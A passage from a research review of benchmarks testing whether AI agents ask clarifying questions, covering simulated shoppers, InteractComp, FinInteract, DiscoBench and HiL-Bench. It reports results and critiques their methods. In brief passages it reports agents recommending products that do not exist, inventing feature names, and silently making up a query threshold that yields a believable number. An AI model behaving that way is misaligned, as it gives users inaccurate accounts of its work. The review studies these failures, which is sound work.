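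Using the same simulated shopper throughout doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) reports an experiment in which the simulated user gave one chosen agent more favourable feedback. This changed the agents' scores and ranking, but none of four methods for checking simulated users detected the favouritism. Researchers also can't correct for an easy-going simulated user by subtracting a fixed amount from every score, because Seshadri and colleagues found that simulated customers made agents look better than real customers did on moderately difficult tasks, but worse on hard ones. Using a stronger model to simulate the customer won't dependably fix this, since Zhou and colleagues found that more capable models did not reliably behave more like human customers.

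*RealWorldShop* (Yang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. A plan sets when the simulated customer will reveal a hidden requirement, change their mind or reject a product. At each turn the simulator chooses an action that fits the plan, then a language model, Kimi K2.6, puts it into words. This makes early disclosure less likely but doesn't eliminate it. In a check of 200 customer profiles, the simulator scored 0.88 out of 1 for not revealing hidden goals or constraints too soon, the lowest of its six scores for staying in character.

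Customers in RealWorldShop can also lose patience and leave, a penalty for wasted turns that EComAgentBench and ShopSimulator lack. Impatient, sceptical or hurried customers left early in 27–32% of sessions, and more tolerant ones in 12–19%. Another language model judged GPT-5 successful in 71% of sessions. When customers wanted a single item, success averaged 72% across the systems tested if the opening request was clear and 57% if it was ambiguous.

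Agents may ask too few questions, as that difference suggests, but they also seem to lose track of what customers have said. In sessions that customers left early, agents scored 0.23 for keeping track of this information, on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 0.98 in other sessions. Their clarification scores differed much less, at 1.25 and 1.43. Yang and colleagues then built an agent with a separate record of the customer's requirements, a controller that decides when to ask, search or recommend, and two components that check its claims against the catalogue and its own record. It succeeded in 82% of sessions, compared with 61% without the record of requirements and 66% without the controller.

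The strongest models tested were Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on EComAgentBench and GPT-5 on ShopSimulator. Newer models have since overtaken all three, but no scores for the newer models on either benchmark appear to be available. The reported success rates are therefore a poor guide to what the best agents can do at the end of 2026. The problems with the simulated shoppers, however, do not depend on which agent is tested.

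## CoShop and AcCoRD: shoppers who do not yet know what they want

ChatShop's simulated shopper knows which product it wants and can describe it when asked. *Beyond expert users*, a 2026 study from Stanford University, calls this an expert user and objects to it on two grounds. First, real shoppers often don't have an answer. Someone buying a first pair of hiking boots can't say how deep the lugs should be if they don't know that lugs are the rubber studs on the sole. Second, if the user can answer everything, the agent's best strategy is to ask about everything at the start, which few people would put up with.

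CoShop, the Stanford researchers' own benchmark, and AcCoRD, a second one from 2026, use shoppers who learn what they want partly from what the agent shows or tells them.

### How a preference forms

CoShop's shoppers follow a user model called CoPref. Each shopper has a target product, whose features determine what the shopper will come to prefer. At any moment the shopper is aware of only some of these preferences, called the preference state, which starts small and can only grow. The shopper can talk about only the features in this state, and uses only those features to choose between products at the end.

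A feature's type determines what is needed to add it. CoPref takes its three types from economics, where Phillip Nelson distinguished search from experience qualities in 1970 and Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence qualities in 1973.

| Type of feature | What the shopper needs | What the agent can do | Hiking boots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Nothing, because the preference is already settled | Ask, show an example or explain | Size, price |
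| Experience | To see products that differ in this respect | Show an example | Width |
| Credence | Some knowledge of the subject | Explain | Lug depth |

Economists use these terms more strictly. A buyer learns about an experience quality by using the product, and may be unable to judge a credence quality even then. In CoPref, reading a product description in a chat counts as experience. The same quality can also fall under different types for different shoppers, so an experienced hiker could answer a question about lug depth at once.

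Suppose the target is a brown boot in size 9, under $150, with a wide fit and deep lugs. The shopper first gives the size, price and colour. When the agent asks about width and lug depth, the shopper doesn't know, so the preference state stays the same. The agent then shows two boots and describes one as narrow and the other as wide. The shopper realises that boots differ in width and wants the wide one. The descriptions also give the lug depth, but this has no effect because lug depth is a credence feature, which an example can't open.

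Finally, the agent writes a paragraph explaining that deep lugs grip mud and shallow ones suit hard paths, and the shopper chooses deep ones. If the agent had skipped this step, it might still have recommended the right boot, but next to one identical except for its shallow lugs. The shopper would then have had to pick between them at random.

The value of a question depends on whether the shopper can answer it, as with the shopper who was unsure about the phone's socket. In CoPref, the agent can make the shopper more likely to be able to answer by showing or explaining something first.

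### The study of 25 shoppers

The evidence for the three types comes from the sweater-shopping task, which had 25 participants. For each of ten features, such as price, material and neckline, they could answer a question directly, say they didn't care, or ask for help in the form of examples or a short explanation. All 25 asked for help with at least one feature. Examples led to a stated preference in 85% of cases and explanations in 75%. Eleven participants had features of all three types, and gender was the only feature that had the same type for everyone.

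The survey shows that people often can't answer a direct question. It is weaker evidence that each type of feature needs its own kind of help, because participants received whichever kind they requested. Nobody who asked for an explanation got examples instead, so the survey can't show that examples would have failed. It also counted any written answer as a formed preference, even one the participant might have dropped a minute later. The researchers recruited the participants by word of mouth, and most were probably under 30.

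### Team accuracy

CoShop covers films, books and H&M clothing, with 100 simulated shoppers for each. Every shopper is modelled on a real customer, and the target is an item that customer recently bought, read or rated highly. The agent talks to the shopper for up to five turns and may ask 20 questions, show ten items and retrieve 50 from the catalogue in that time. It then searches alone, with a limit of 250 retrievals, and writes a report recommending five items. The shopper picks one, and team accuracy is the share of sessions in which that item is the target.

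The researchers also tested the agents with all preferences given at the start, and with shoppers who could answer a question about any feature. The table gives team accuracy averaged over the three catalogues, with clothing alone in the last column.

| Model | All preferences given | Shopper can answer anything | CoPref shopper | CoPref shopper, clothing only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94.3% | 51.3% | 27.6% | 37% |
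| GPT-5.2 | 62.7% | 57.0% | 27.7% | 56% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 40.0% | 64.7% | 36.0% | 42% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.7% | 30.0% | 19.0% | 26% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.3% | 33.3% | 16.3% | 33% |

No model exceeded 56% on any catalogue with CoPref shoppers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell about 67 points from its score with all preferences given, but it lost 43 of those points even with shoppers who could answer any question. The other 24 come from features for which asking doesn't elicit a preference. By contrast, GPT-5.2 lost about 6 points when it had to ask and another 29 when some questions stopped working. Half-formed preferences make the task much harder for both models, but they don't explain most of Claude's fall.

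Some of the scores in the first column are too low to serve as ceilings. When given all preferences, Claude Haiku 4.5 exceeded its text-length limit in 96 of 100 film sessions, and it exceeded the limit with books too. GPT-4.1 mini often kept searching after its budget ran out and never finished.

To set a floor, the researchers ran two simple programs that searched using only the shopper's opening preferences, without any conversation, and ranked the results at random or by popularity. Neither program exceeded 1% team accuracy on any catalogue. This is unsurprising, because the researchers left each opening request one feature short of what a search would need to find the target. Claude Sonnet 4.6 closed about 29% of the gap between this floor and the ceiling.

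### Where the conversations fail

A team can fail because the target is missing from the agent's list or because the shopper picks something else from it. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the target was on the list in about 32% of sessions, and the shopper chose it in 28%. The great majority of failures therefore occurred because the target was missing from the list.

The last step mattered more for GPT-5.2 on clothing, where 65% of the lists contained the target but only 56% of the shoppers chose it. When the researchers repeated this step with complete product descriptions and shoppers who knew all their preferences, the shoppers chose better, and they chose the target more often than the agents had ranked it first.

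Both kinds of failure happen because the models learn too little about what shoppers want. No model brought out more than 54% of the shoppers' preferences on any catalogue. GPT-5.2 ended 37% of its conversations after two turns and then searched extensively on its own. A fifth of its questions asked shoppers to confirm something they had already said. In one session about a T-shirt, it asked eight times in a row whether the shopper was "still set on" details such as short sleeves and no hood. Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended products that didn't exist in 47% of its conversations.

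Two published conversations with the same simulated shopper, who wants a black cotton dress, show how seeing products can reveal preferences that questions miss. GPT-5.2 used all 20 of its questions before it looked at the catalogue. When it then showed six dresses, the shopper discovered a preference for a collar, a gathered waist and a price under $40. The next search found the target. This session lasted ten turns, twice the limit in the main test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 asked eight questions and ended the conversation without showing any dresses. Its summary listed "no strong preference" for budget and closure, although the target cost under $40 and had buttons.

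According to *Beyond expert users*, no model opened any credence features during conversation, because none volunteered explanations. The two dress sessions contradict the first claim, since in both the shopper asked about fabrics, the agent explained them, and the shopper then wanted cotton. The agents do seem to have rarely offered explanations unprompted, but their instructions both encouraged and discouraged doing so. The prompt described all three situations a shopper might be in but also told the agent to keep its messages brief, while the simulator counted an explanation only if it was at least a paragraph long.

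The most successful remedy was to replace the agents' descriptions of example products with ones that listed every feature in the catalogue. GPT-4.1 mini then brought out 61% of preferences instead of 44%, and team accuracy rose from 36% to 46%. Access to the customer's past purchases or ratings lowered its team accuracy to 24%, perhaps because it relied on the record and explored less in conversation.

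The success of the longer descriptions also exposes a weakness in CoShop. The simulated shopper can form a preference about an experience feature as soon as a description mentions it, but a real shopper would be unlikely to absorb all 77 possible clothing features from a list. CoShop rewards agents for overloading the shopper with product details, even though it discourages them from asking too many questions.

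### AcCoRD's four kinds of preference

*AcCoRD* has 100 shopping tasks built on WebShop's catalogue and 100 travel-booking tasks. A language model plays the user and follows a different rule for each kind of preference. In one shopping task, the user wants protein powder. The last two columns of the table show how well Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest of the five models tested, satisfied each kind of preference, on a scale from 0 to 1.

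| Kind of preference | Example and rule | Shopping | Travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstated | Must be dairy-free, but the user says so only if asked | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Flexible | Should be free of genetically modified ingredients, but a product that isn't still earns 0.4 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Unachievable | Wants strawberry, which is unavailable, and accepts vanilla once the agent says so | 0.82 | 0.61 |
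| Triggered | Wants 19 servings, but reveals this only if the agent mentions that size | 0.23 | 0.65 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 satisfied every preference in 25.7% of the shopping tasks and 21% of the travel tasks. No model reached 30% in either.

The scores for different kinds of preference aren't directly comparable. Agents score highly on flexible preferences partly because they get some credit even when they miss one. For unachievable preferences, an agent can earn full marks by buying the fallback, vanilla, without discussing the unavailable strawberry. The travel tasks make it harder to succeed this way by including an option that satisfies everything except the user's fallback. Claude's lower score on those tasks is probably a better measure of how well it negotiates.

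Triggered preferences were the hardest kind in the shopping tasks, where no model scored above 0.30 on them. They are the closest to CoPref's experience features, since the agent has to present something before the user can want it. But the shopping tasks contain only about 35 of them, and some are odd, such as wanting exactly 19 servings only after hearing the number. The simulated shopper also failed to reveal a triggered preference in about a fifth of the cases where it should have, so some failures are not the agent's fault. In the travel tasks, the agent chooses from about 14 options per booking and may satisfy a triggered preference by picking the right option for other reasons.

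### Prompting agents to notice uncertainty

AcCoRD also tested a version of ReAct that makes the agent declare before every step whether it is unsure about a relevant preference. If it is unsure, it must message the user. Otherwise, it must act in the shop or booking system.

This didn't help reliably. Llama 3.1 70B asked so many questions that it completed only 22.5% of the travel tasks, compared with 95.7% under ordinary ReAct. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sent about 70% more messages in the shop, but its overall score barely changed (0.711 and 0.715). It did slightly better on unstated preferences, slightly worse on unachievable ones and no better on triggered ones. GPT-5.1's score for triggered preferences rose from 0.18 to 0.30, but there were so few of them that this could easily be chance.

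The prompt may have encouraged the wrong kind of exploration. It required an unsure agent to write to the user and barred it from browsing in that step, but browsing is how the agent would learn that a product comes in an unusual size or has a feature worth mentioning. The agent also can't be unsure about a preference it has never considered, so the rule would not lead it to ask about one.

### Showing compared with asking

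In CoShop and AcCoRD, searching the catalogue can improve the conversation as well as the final choice. An agent that has seen the products knows which features vary and can show the user real alternatives. One of GPT-5.2's early questions about the dress was which country it would ship to, but the catalogue didn't cover shipping.

*DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee et al., 2026) reports something similar in writing and drawing. Its simulated users start with a broad wish, such as a poem about an animal, and can't yet say that they want a pet, let alone a cat. They can't answer "what type of pet?", but a draft about a cat can make them realise what is missing. The researchers prompted two small models to help users discover such wishes. One mostly asked questions that the users couldn't answer, and its discovery score in drawing fell from 45.6% to 40.0%. The other offered concrete options, and its score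 in creative writing rose from 35.2% to 39.0%.

Showing products worked badly in ChatShop, but largely because of the rules for its shopper. CoPref's rules favour showing products, since its shopper can't answer questions about most features. Agents that mainly ask questions are bound to do badly with CoPref, so their low scores alone can't show that questions work badly with real shoppers. Whether the result applies to real shoppers depends on how closely the rules match people's behaviour.

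### How far the user models match people

CoShop infers which features each of its 100 customers per catalogue understands from that customer's past choices. If the customer chose items with the target's value for a feature more than twice as often as the catalogue average, the feature counts as search. If the customer chose them less than half as often as the average, or never, it counts as credence. Most features in between count as experience.

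This measures taste more than knowledge, and the results can be strange. The author's name is a credence feature for all 100 readers, so the agent would have to explain it before any of them could prefer a particular author. Price was an experience feature for the dress shopper, although CoPref describes price as a typical search feature.

The simulator also misinterprets some questions. In a check of 50 questions, it correctly identified the relevant features, or correctly found none, 74% of the time. When it found none, human annotators disagreed about 40% of the time. In the dress session, GPT-5.2 asked about the neckline, a search feature for this shopper. The simulator did not link the question to that feature, so the shopper said any neckline was fine, then rejected dresses without a collar.

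CoShop's instructions deliberately allow a simulated shopper who has not yet formed a preference to reply "I'm open to anything". A real person who says this usually means it, so an agent that stops asking has understood the words correctly. CoShop may therefore penalise agents for assuming that a shopper does not care, when the shopper gave them no way to tell that they had not yet decided.

The researchers tried to remove misunderstandings by making agents name the catalogue feature behind each question, example or explanation. GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 36% to 6%, apparently because it invented feature names. The experiment therefore can't show how much the simulator's errors lowered the original scores.

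AcCoRD's checks are narrower. A language model judged whether the simulated users followed their instructions, and 94% of the shopper's messages passed every applicable test. This shows that the simulator mostly does what its designers intended, but AcCoRD does not compare it with human shoppers.

The best evidence that such a user model is useful comes from Kim and colleagues. They trained language models with their simulated users, then had 75 people complete writing tasks with the trained model or with alternatives. People finished sooner with the trained model and were more satisfied with it. This suggests that the simulated users resemble people in some way that matters, at least for writing. Neither CoShop nor AcCoRD has a comparable test with shoppers.

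Making a simulator more realistic in one respect can also make it worse in others. When Zhou and colleagues prompted a simulated customer to act more like the people they had studied, some of its habits became more human, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. They recommend using simulators for broad comparisons of agents, then repeating a smaller set of tasks with people to see whether the ranking holds. Recruiting a varied group would help, since Seshadri and colleagues found that simulated customers predicted agents' success much less accurately for speakers of African American English than for speakers of Standard American English.

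The agent may also influence what people want, which is a harder problem. CoPref fixes the target in advance, so an example can only reveal a preference that was already there. Kim and colleagues make the same assumption and acknowledge that real users may start with no direction, which gives the assistant more influence over what they end up wanting. A shopper who sees only expensive boots may decide that hiking requires expensive boots. Good's theorem would not apply then, because the agent would be changing what it was investigating. CoShop can't detect this steering, because its shoppers never come to want anything their target lacks.

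## InteractComp: web searches that cannot succeed without a question

An agent's questions can influence what a shopper wants. Searching for a fact avoids this problem because the correct answer stays the same whatever the agent asks. *InteractComp* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses such searches to test whether agents notice that a request is ambiguous and ask about it. The benchmark has 210 questions, 139 in English and 71 in Chinese.

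The InteractComp paper contrasts its benchmark with BrowseComp, a 2025 benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web. A BrowseComp question contains all the clues the agent needs, so the agent can in principle answer it with enough searching. InteractComp questions leave out the clues needed to identify the answer, and the agent can get them only by asking a simulated user.

### An obscure answer and a famous lookalike

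The annotators, who were master's and doctoral students, began each question by pairing an obscure target with a better-known lookalike. They listed the attributes the two share and used only those to write the question. They put the attributes that distinguish the target into notes for the simulated user.

One pair is baseball and Hornussen, a Swiss team sport. The question describes a "team-based striking sport" in which players take turns hitting a projectile and the other side tries to intercept it in the air. The projectile often exceeds 100 miles per hour, and players need protective gear. Baseball fits this description well enough. The hidden notes describe Hornussen's plastic puck, the whip-like swing with a long wooden rod, the defenders who block the puck with wooden boards, and the fan-shaped field about 300 metres long.

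The agent has ten rounds, and in each it can search the web, ask the user a yes/no question or give its final answer. GPT-4o plays the user and may reply only "yes", "no" or "I don't know", based on the notes. If the agent asks whether the projectile is a ball, the reply is "no", which rules out baseball. If it asks whether the defenders carry boards, the reply is "yes", which points strongly to Hornussen. If it asks whether the sport is Swiss, the reply is "I don't know", because the notes don't mention a country.

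Deng and colleagues chose yes/no questions so that the agent would have to think of a useful distinction itself instead of requesting every missing detail. Its instructions tell it to gather evidence before answering, warn that its first understanding is probably incomplete, and forbid it to ask whether a particular candidate is the answer.

### Checking that a search is not enough

Other annotators checked that each target, and nothing else, matched both the question and the notes. They also looked through the first five pages of Google results to confirm that a direct search would not answer the question. The researchers then gave the questions to GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 without letting them ask the user anything. If at least two of the three answered correctly, the annotators revised the question to make it more ambiguous.

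This last check can lower the three models' scores, because it removes questions they can answer unaided but keeps questions that only other models can. The effect on the ranking seems small. With search alone, GPT-5 still scored highest of the eight models, at 9.5%, while the six models not used in the screening scored between 6.7% and 8.8%. GPT-5's lead might have been larger on unscreened questions.

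The pairing of each target with a more famous lookalike may matter more. The correct answer is always the less famous candidate, but a real person who described such a sport would probably mean baseball. An agent that answers "baseball" may be guessing sensibly, yet InteractComp always marks that answer wrong. The agent should still ask, since asking carries no penalty within the round limit. But high confidence on InteractComp doesn't prove that a model would be overconfident with ordinary users. An agent could also raise its score without asking anything, by learning to name the more obscure candidate. Like ChatShop, InteractComp has no fully specified requests.

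### Searching in place of asking

Deng and colleagues tested eight models with different sources of information. In the table, "both" is the main test, in which the agent can search and ask questions, and "full notes" means the agent received the hidden notes at the start.

| Model | Answer only | Search only | Ask only | Both | Full notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7.6% | 9.5% | 25.2% | 13.7% | 67.9% |
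| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.9% | 7.3% | 15.7% | 7.5% | 59.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.1% | 8.3% | 15.2% | 11.7% | 65.3% |
| GLM-4.5 | 2.4% | 6.7% | 14.3% | 7.1% | 64.8% |
| OpenAI o3 | 5.2% | 8.8% | 12.9% | 10.0% | 71.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.4% | 7.3% | 12.4% | 10.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-4o | 2.4% | 7.8% | 7.6% | 7.6% | 40.9% |
| Kimi-K2 | 1.4% | 7.5% | 6.7% | 6.5% | 53.4% |

When GPT-5 could both search and ask, it closed only about 7% of the gap between the score with search alone and the score with the full notes. Its score when it could only ask would have closed 27%. With both tools, it could have ignored the search engine and matched that score, so having search available seems to have made GPT-5 worse.

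Six of the other seven models also did better without search, though Kimi-K2's difference is negligible. GLM-4.5 is the clearest case. With both tools, it asked a question in 0.25% of its rounds, or roughly once every 60 tasks, and scored about the same as with search alone. Its score doubled when it could get information only by asking.

The agent's instructions, which require evidence before an answer, may help explain this. An agent with a search engine can comply by searching, but without one it has to ask. Removing search may therefore work like a mild version of forcing the agent to ask questions. Search results could also do harm by filling the agent's context with pages about the famous lookalike.

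In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) found a similar effect in a simpler setting. They gave ten models 1,000 trivia questions, 575 of them ambiguous, with and without relevant Wikipedia passages. Most models recognised well over half of the ambiguous questions when asked to judge ambiguity, but almost always just answered when asked for an answer. Even the models most inclined to ask for clarification did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous questions, and less often when given the passages. The models seem to have taken the passages as a sign that the question was answerable. They were old models, with GPT-4.1 among the newest, and many also called unambiguous questions ambiguous. Their recognition rates therefore overstate how well they could tell the two apart.

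The 7% figure for GPT-5 should be read with caution because the ceiling is not exactly the score an ideal questioner could reach. The notes often run to 60–100 words, and ten yes/no answers can convey only part of that. On the other hand, the agents given the notes had only one round, so they couldn't search before answering. They had to recognise Hornussen from its description, and might have scored higher if they could have looked it up. Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Search Agents Should Ask* that some of InteractComp's questions depend more on what a model already knows than on searching, and that yes/no replies don't capture how real users describe things.

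### More rounds, compulsory questions and fuller answers

The limit on rounds was not what kept GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 from asking more questions. Deng and colleagues varied the limit on 50 of the benchmark's questions. When they raised it from 5 rounds to 20, GPT-5 went from asking 1.1 questions per task to 1.9, and its accuracy rose from 14% to 20%. Claude Sonnet 4 went from 0.2 questions to 0.8, and its accuracy rose from 6% to 8%. Both could have asked many more questions within the limit.

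InteractComp then required the agent to ask a minimum number of questions before answering, much as ChatShop had. With a minimum of eight, GPT-5 averaged 9.4 questions and scored 40%, double the 20% it had reached with 20 rounds and no minimum. The model could evidently ask useful questions but had stopped asking too soon. Raising the minimum to ten brought no further gain.

This doubling was from 10 to 20 correct answers in a sample of 50, so its exact size is uncertain. The rise was also uneven. GPT-5 still scored only 20% when it averaged about six questions, and it improved clearly only when it asked eight or more.

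Other models gained less from the same treatment:

| Model | Free choice, 20 rounds | Minimum of eight questions | Best score with any minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 10% | 16% | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8% | 16% | 18% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8% | 6% | 6% |

GPT-4o-mini had already asked more than the others when it was free to choose, and asking even more didn't help it.

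Yes/no replies contain little information, so Deng and colleagues also let the simulated user answer in free-form sentences. On the full set of questions, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 13.7% to 25.7%, which closes about 28% of the gap. DeepSeek-V3.1 rose from 11.7% to 17.1%, even though it asked questions in a smaller share of its rounds than before. Claude Sonnet 4 hardly changed. Fuller answers make each question more useful, but they can't help an agent that doesn't ask. The researchers did not test free-form answers together with a minimum number of questions, which would show how much of the remaining gap comes from asking too little.

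### Failing to ask and asking the wrong thing

Deng and colleagues sorted the failures of three models into four groups. "Overconfidence" means answering with minimal interaction, and "identification error" means searching and asking but still settling on the wrong candidate. The two smaller groups are failures where the user could not answer the agent's questions and failures where the agent could not find the evidence.

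For GPT-5, 70.5% of failures were overconfidence and 17.1% were identification errors. For Claude Sonnet 4, 87.8% were identification errors and only 1.0% were overconfidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell in between. InteractComp concludes that GPT-5 fails mostly because it doesn't ask, and Claude fails mostly because it asks the wrong question.

The conclusion about GPT-5 fits the experiment with compulsory questions, in which its accuracy doubled. The conclusion about Claude is harder to accept. In the sample of 50 tasks, with ten rounds, Claude averaged 0.7 questions per task, so it must have asked nothing in at least 30% of them. Most of those tasks presumably ended in failure, yet almost none of Claude's failures were labeled as overconfidence. Claude searched a good deal, and a long series of searches may have been counted as a serious attempt to resolve the ambiguity. Claude probably failed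 many tasks without asking anything, but its accuracy rose only modestly when it had to ask, so poor questions or poor use of the answers must also be part of its problem.

GPT-4o-mini is a better example of an agent that asks the wrong things. In the main test, it asked a question in 74% of its rounds, far more than any other model, and scored 7.1%. On a sample of 50 test questions, it asked 269 questions while GPT-5 asked 113, but its answers improved only about a fifth as much as GPT-5's after asking.

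A published session about Hornussen shows how an agent can ask questions and still answer wrongly. The agent asked whether the projectile was a ball (no), whether it was a puck (yes) and whether players hit it with sticks (yes). It then asked whether the sport was played on ice, and the user didn't know. The agent searched three times for puck sports, found only pages about hockey, and answered "Ice Hockey" with a confidence of 75 out of 100. Its first question had ruled out one famous lookalike, but it moved on to another. It never asked about the field or the defenders' equipment, or noticed that hockey players don't take turns hitting the puck.

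The simulated user is partly to blame. Anyone thinking of Hornussen would know that it isn't played on ice, but the notes don't say so. Two human annotators, who also saw only the notes, mostly gave the same replies as GPT-4o to 100 questions. This shows that GPT-4o followed the notes reasonably well, but not that the notes contain everything a real user would know. The same problem affects *Clarify-Then-Search* (2026), a later test in which agents may ask questions before a long web search. When agents could ask only one question, 60–70% of the replies were "unknown". Some of those questions were surely poor, but others may have been sensible ones about something the hidden description omitted.

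Tao and colleagues' own benchmark, DiscoBench, separates the two abilities more cleanly. Its 211 multi-step searches, mostly in Chinese, mix ambiguous and unambiguous steps, and an unnecessary question counts as an error. Qwen3.6-Max asked only 0.07 questions per task, but 94.7% of its questions were judged accurate, and it completed 12.3% of the tasks. MiniMax-M2.7 asked nearly nine times as often and completed 16.1%, although its questions led to progress only 61% of the time.

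### Models after 2025

Deng and colleagues also claim that models made no progress at asking questions over a 15-month period. In that time, scores on BrowseComp rose from about 10% to 70%, while scores on InteractComp stayed between roughly 6% and 14%. The newest models in this comparison date from 2025, so it doesn't cover the models of late 2026.

Even for the earlier period, the contrast is probably overstated. The screening removed questions that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, two of the newest models, could answer without asking, which would tend to flatten the trend. Measured progress also depends on the test setting. GPT-4o scored 7.6% both in the main test and when it could only ask. GPT-5 scored 13.7% in the main test but 25.2% when it could only ask, more than three times GPT-4o's score. The ability to ask useful questions had therefore improved, even though agents seldom used it.

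Some of the rise in BrowseComp scores may come from familiarity with the test. *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (2026) warns that the benchmark's questions and answers increasingly appear in papers, leaderboards and logs. Scores have kept rising, and Steel.dev's leaderboard listed Claude Opus 5 at 90.8% in July 2026.

There appear to be no comparable InteractComp scores for 2026 models, but several later benchmarks use a similar design. The closest is *FinInteract* (Wang, Kwok and colleagues, 2026), a set of 173 questions about company accounts. One question is about Meta's operating income, which could mean $46.75 billion for the whole company or $62.87 billion for its main segment. The simulated user again answers yes, no or "I don't know". Being able to question the user as well as search did not help 11 of the 16 models. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 46% with search alone and 44% when it could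 also ask, and GPT-5.6 fell from 36% to 30%.

These models asked questions, nearly always about the right kind of ambiguity, so a failure to ask can't explain their results. When GPT-5 had to ask four questions, its accuracy fell from 20.2% to 1.5%, although it scored 95.4% when it received the missing context. Requiring a model to ask questions can evidently lower its accuracy greatly as well as raise it. People who took the test with the same yes/no questions reached only 30%, which suggests that the format makes the missing information hard to obtain.

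Asking looks more effective in DiscoBench, where the simulated user supplies a clue in words and, by design, one clue resolves each ambiguity. Agents that searched and then asked got past 93.4% of the ambiguous steps, compared with 56.5% for those that guessed directly and 51.9% for those that kept searching and then guessed. The agents chose their own approach, so they may have kept searching partly because the step was harder. But a model that has found several plausible candidates and still doesn't ask makes much the same mistake as GLM-4.5 did.

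The best model on DiscoBench, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, completed 43.1% of the tasks, and 71.4% when the researchers removed the ambiguity. A prompt that warned agents about possible ambiguity raised the average across ten models from 28.6% to 33.7%, a smaller gain than one would expect if forgetting to ask were the only problem.

*Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) turns BrowseComp-style questions into ambiguous ones. The simulated user opens with two weak clues, offers more details if the agent needs them, and holds 2 to 20 further clues. Five models, including GPT-6 Astra, averaged 32.7% when they could ask freely. This is well above the scores on InteractComp, but the tests aren't comparable, because here the user invites questions and answers a broad one with the strongest remaining clue.

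The same researchers provide the best evidence that newer models choose their questions better, although it comes from customer service. On telephone-support tasks, how often a model asked did not predict how much it gained. GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per session and gained 5.5 percentage points over a version that could not ask, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9 points.

An agent can learn to ask better questions and still ask too few. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), a model recovered 27.7% of hidden details before training and 78.2% after. But when the trained model could decide when to stop, it still asked too few questions and missed details that it recovered when it had to ask a fixed number.

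## HiL-Bench: gaps that appear only once the work has begun

An InteractComp question is ambiguous from the moment the agent reads it, but in ordinary work a gap often shows up later, when a programmer opens the code or an analyst looks at the data. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents notice such gaps and ask about them.

Researchers at Scale AI, a company that builds training data and tests for AI developers, made HiL-Bench from 300 existing tasks. They took 150 from SWE-Bench Pro, where agents change the code of real software projects, and 150 from BIRD, where agents answer questions by querying a database in SQL. Annotators then added three to five gaps to every task, 1,131 in all. Of these, 42% are missing facts, 36% are ambiguous wordings and 22% are contradictions, such as a request for statistics on northern California schools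 that names southern ones. The agent can ask a simulated colleague questions at any point.

### Counting quick pit stops

One database task requires the agent to count "quick pit stops" without defining "quick." An agent that opens the database will presumably find the length of each stop but no cut-off. If it picks 25 seconds, the query runs and returns a believable number, with no error message to show that the agent made up the threshold.

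If the agent asks how short a stop must be to count as quick, it should get the exact figure. The simulated colleague is a tool built on Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model. The tool compares each question with a list of the task's gaps and sample wordings. If the question targets a gap, the tool returns the stored answer. Otherwise it returns "irrelevant question", which an agent would probably get for asking the colleague to clarify the requirements in general. Once it has the figure, the agent has at least two more gaps to find, and it fails the task if it gets any of them wrong.

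The annotators had to make each answer specific, hard to guess and impossible to find in the agent's environment. They could not hide common defaults, such as three retries after a failed connection, because an experienced programmer would guess them. The answer to one gap also could not reveal the answer to another.

### Two checks on every task

Elfeki and colleagues tested each task under two conditions before including it. A task qualified only if at most 5% of their reference models' attempts passed without the tool (necessity) and at least one model came close to a 90% pass rate when given every answer at the start (sufficiency).

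HiL-Bench needs both checks because a task that no model passes without the tool might be too hard, and a task that models pass with all the answers might be just as easy to pass by guessing. With both checks, pass rates are near zero without the tool and near 90% with all the answers, so a capable agent that fails must have lacked an answer or misused one. InteractComp's screening dealt only with guessing and set no minimum score for agents that had the full notes.

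The checks isolate the decision to ask somewhat less cleanly than the paper suggests, because the agent also has to word a question that the tool accepts and then change its work to fit the answer. The ceiling also only has to hold for one model. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 69% of the programming tasks when given all the information, so it would probably have failed nearly a third of them regardless of what it asked.

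An agent that asks also gets its answers partway through the work, whereas the ceiling is for an agent that has them from the start. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured the effect of this delay by giving agents the missing information at fixed points, without waiting for a question. When the goal of a short tool-use task was unclear, agents that learned it after 10% of the work succeeded in at least one of three attempts 78% of the time. This fell to 50% for agents that learned it after 30% of the work, and to 39% after 70%, which was about the same as for agents that never learned it. Information about which data to use stayed useful for longer. An agent in HiL-Bench may therefore ask the right question too late to benefit, and neither its pass rate nor its count of relevant questions would show that timing was the problem.

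### Looking before asking

Elfeki and colleagues tested whether agents have to start work before they can see the gaps by giving Opus 4.6 the database tasks and the question tool but no access to the database or its documentation. The model asked about 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% when it had access. The drop was smallest for contradictions, because both conflicting statements often appear in the request.

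This is partly a result of how the benchmark was built. Annotators altered the databases and documentation as well as the requests, so an agent that sees only the request often has no sign that anything is missing. The experiment also tested only one model, and only on the database tasks. But it shows that an agent in HiL-Bench has to search before it knows what to ask, whereas in InteractComp a search engine mostly gave agents a reason not to ask. An agent that asked all its questions at the start would do badly here, though that is a decent policy in ChatShop.

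### Ask-F1

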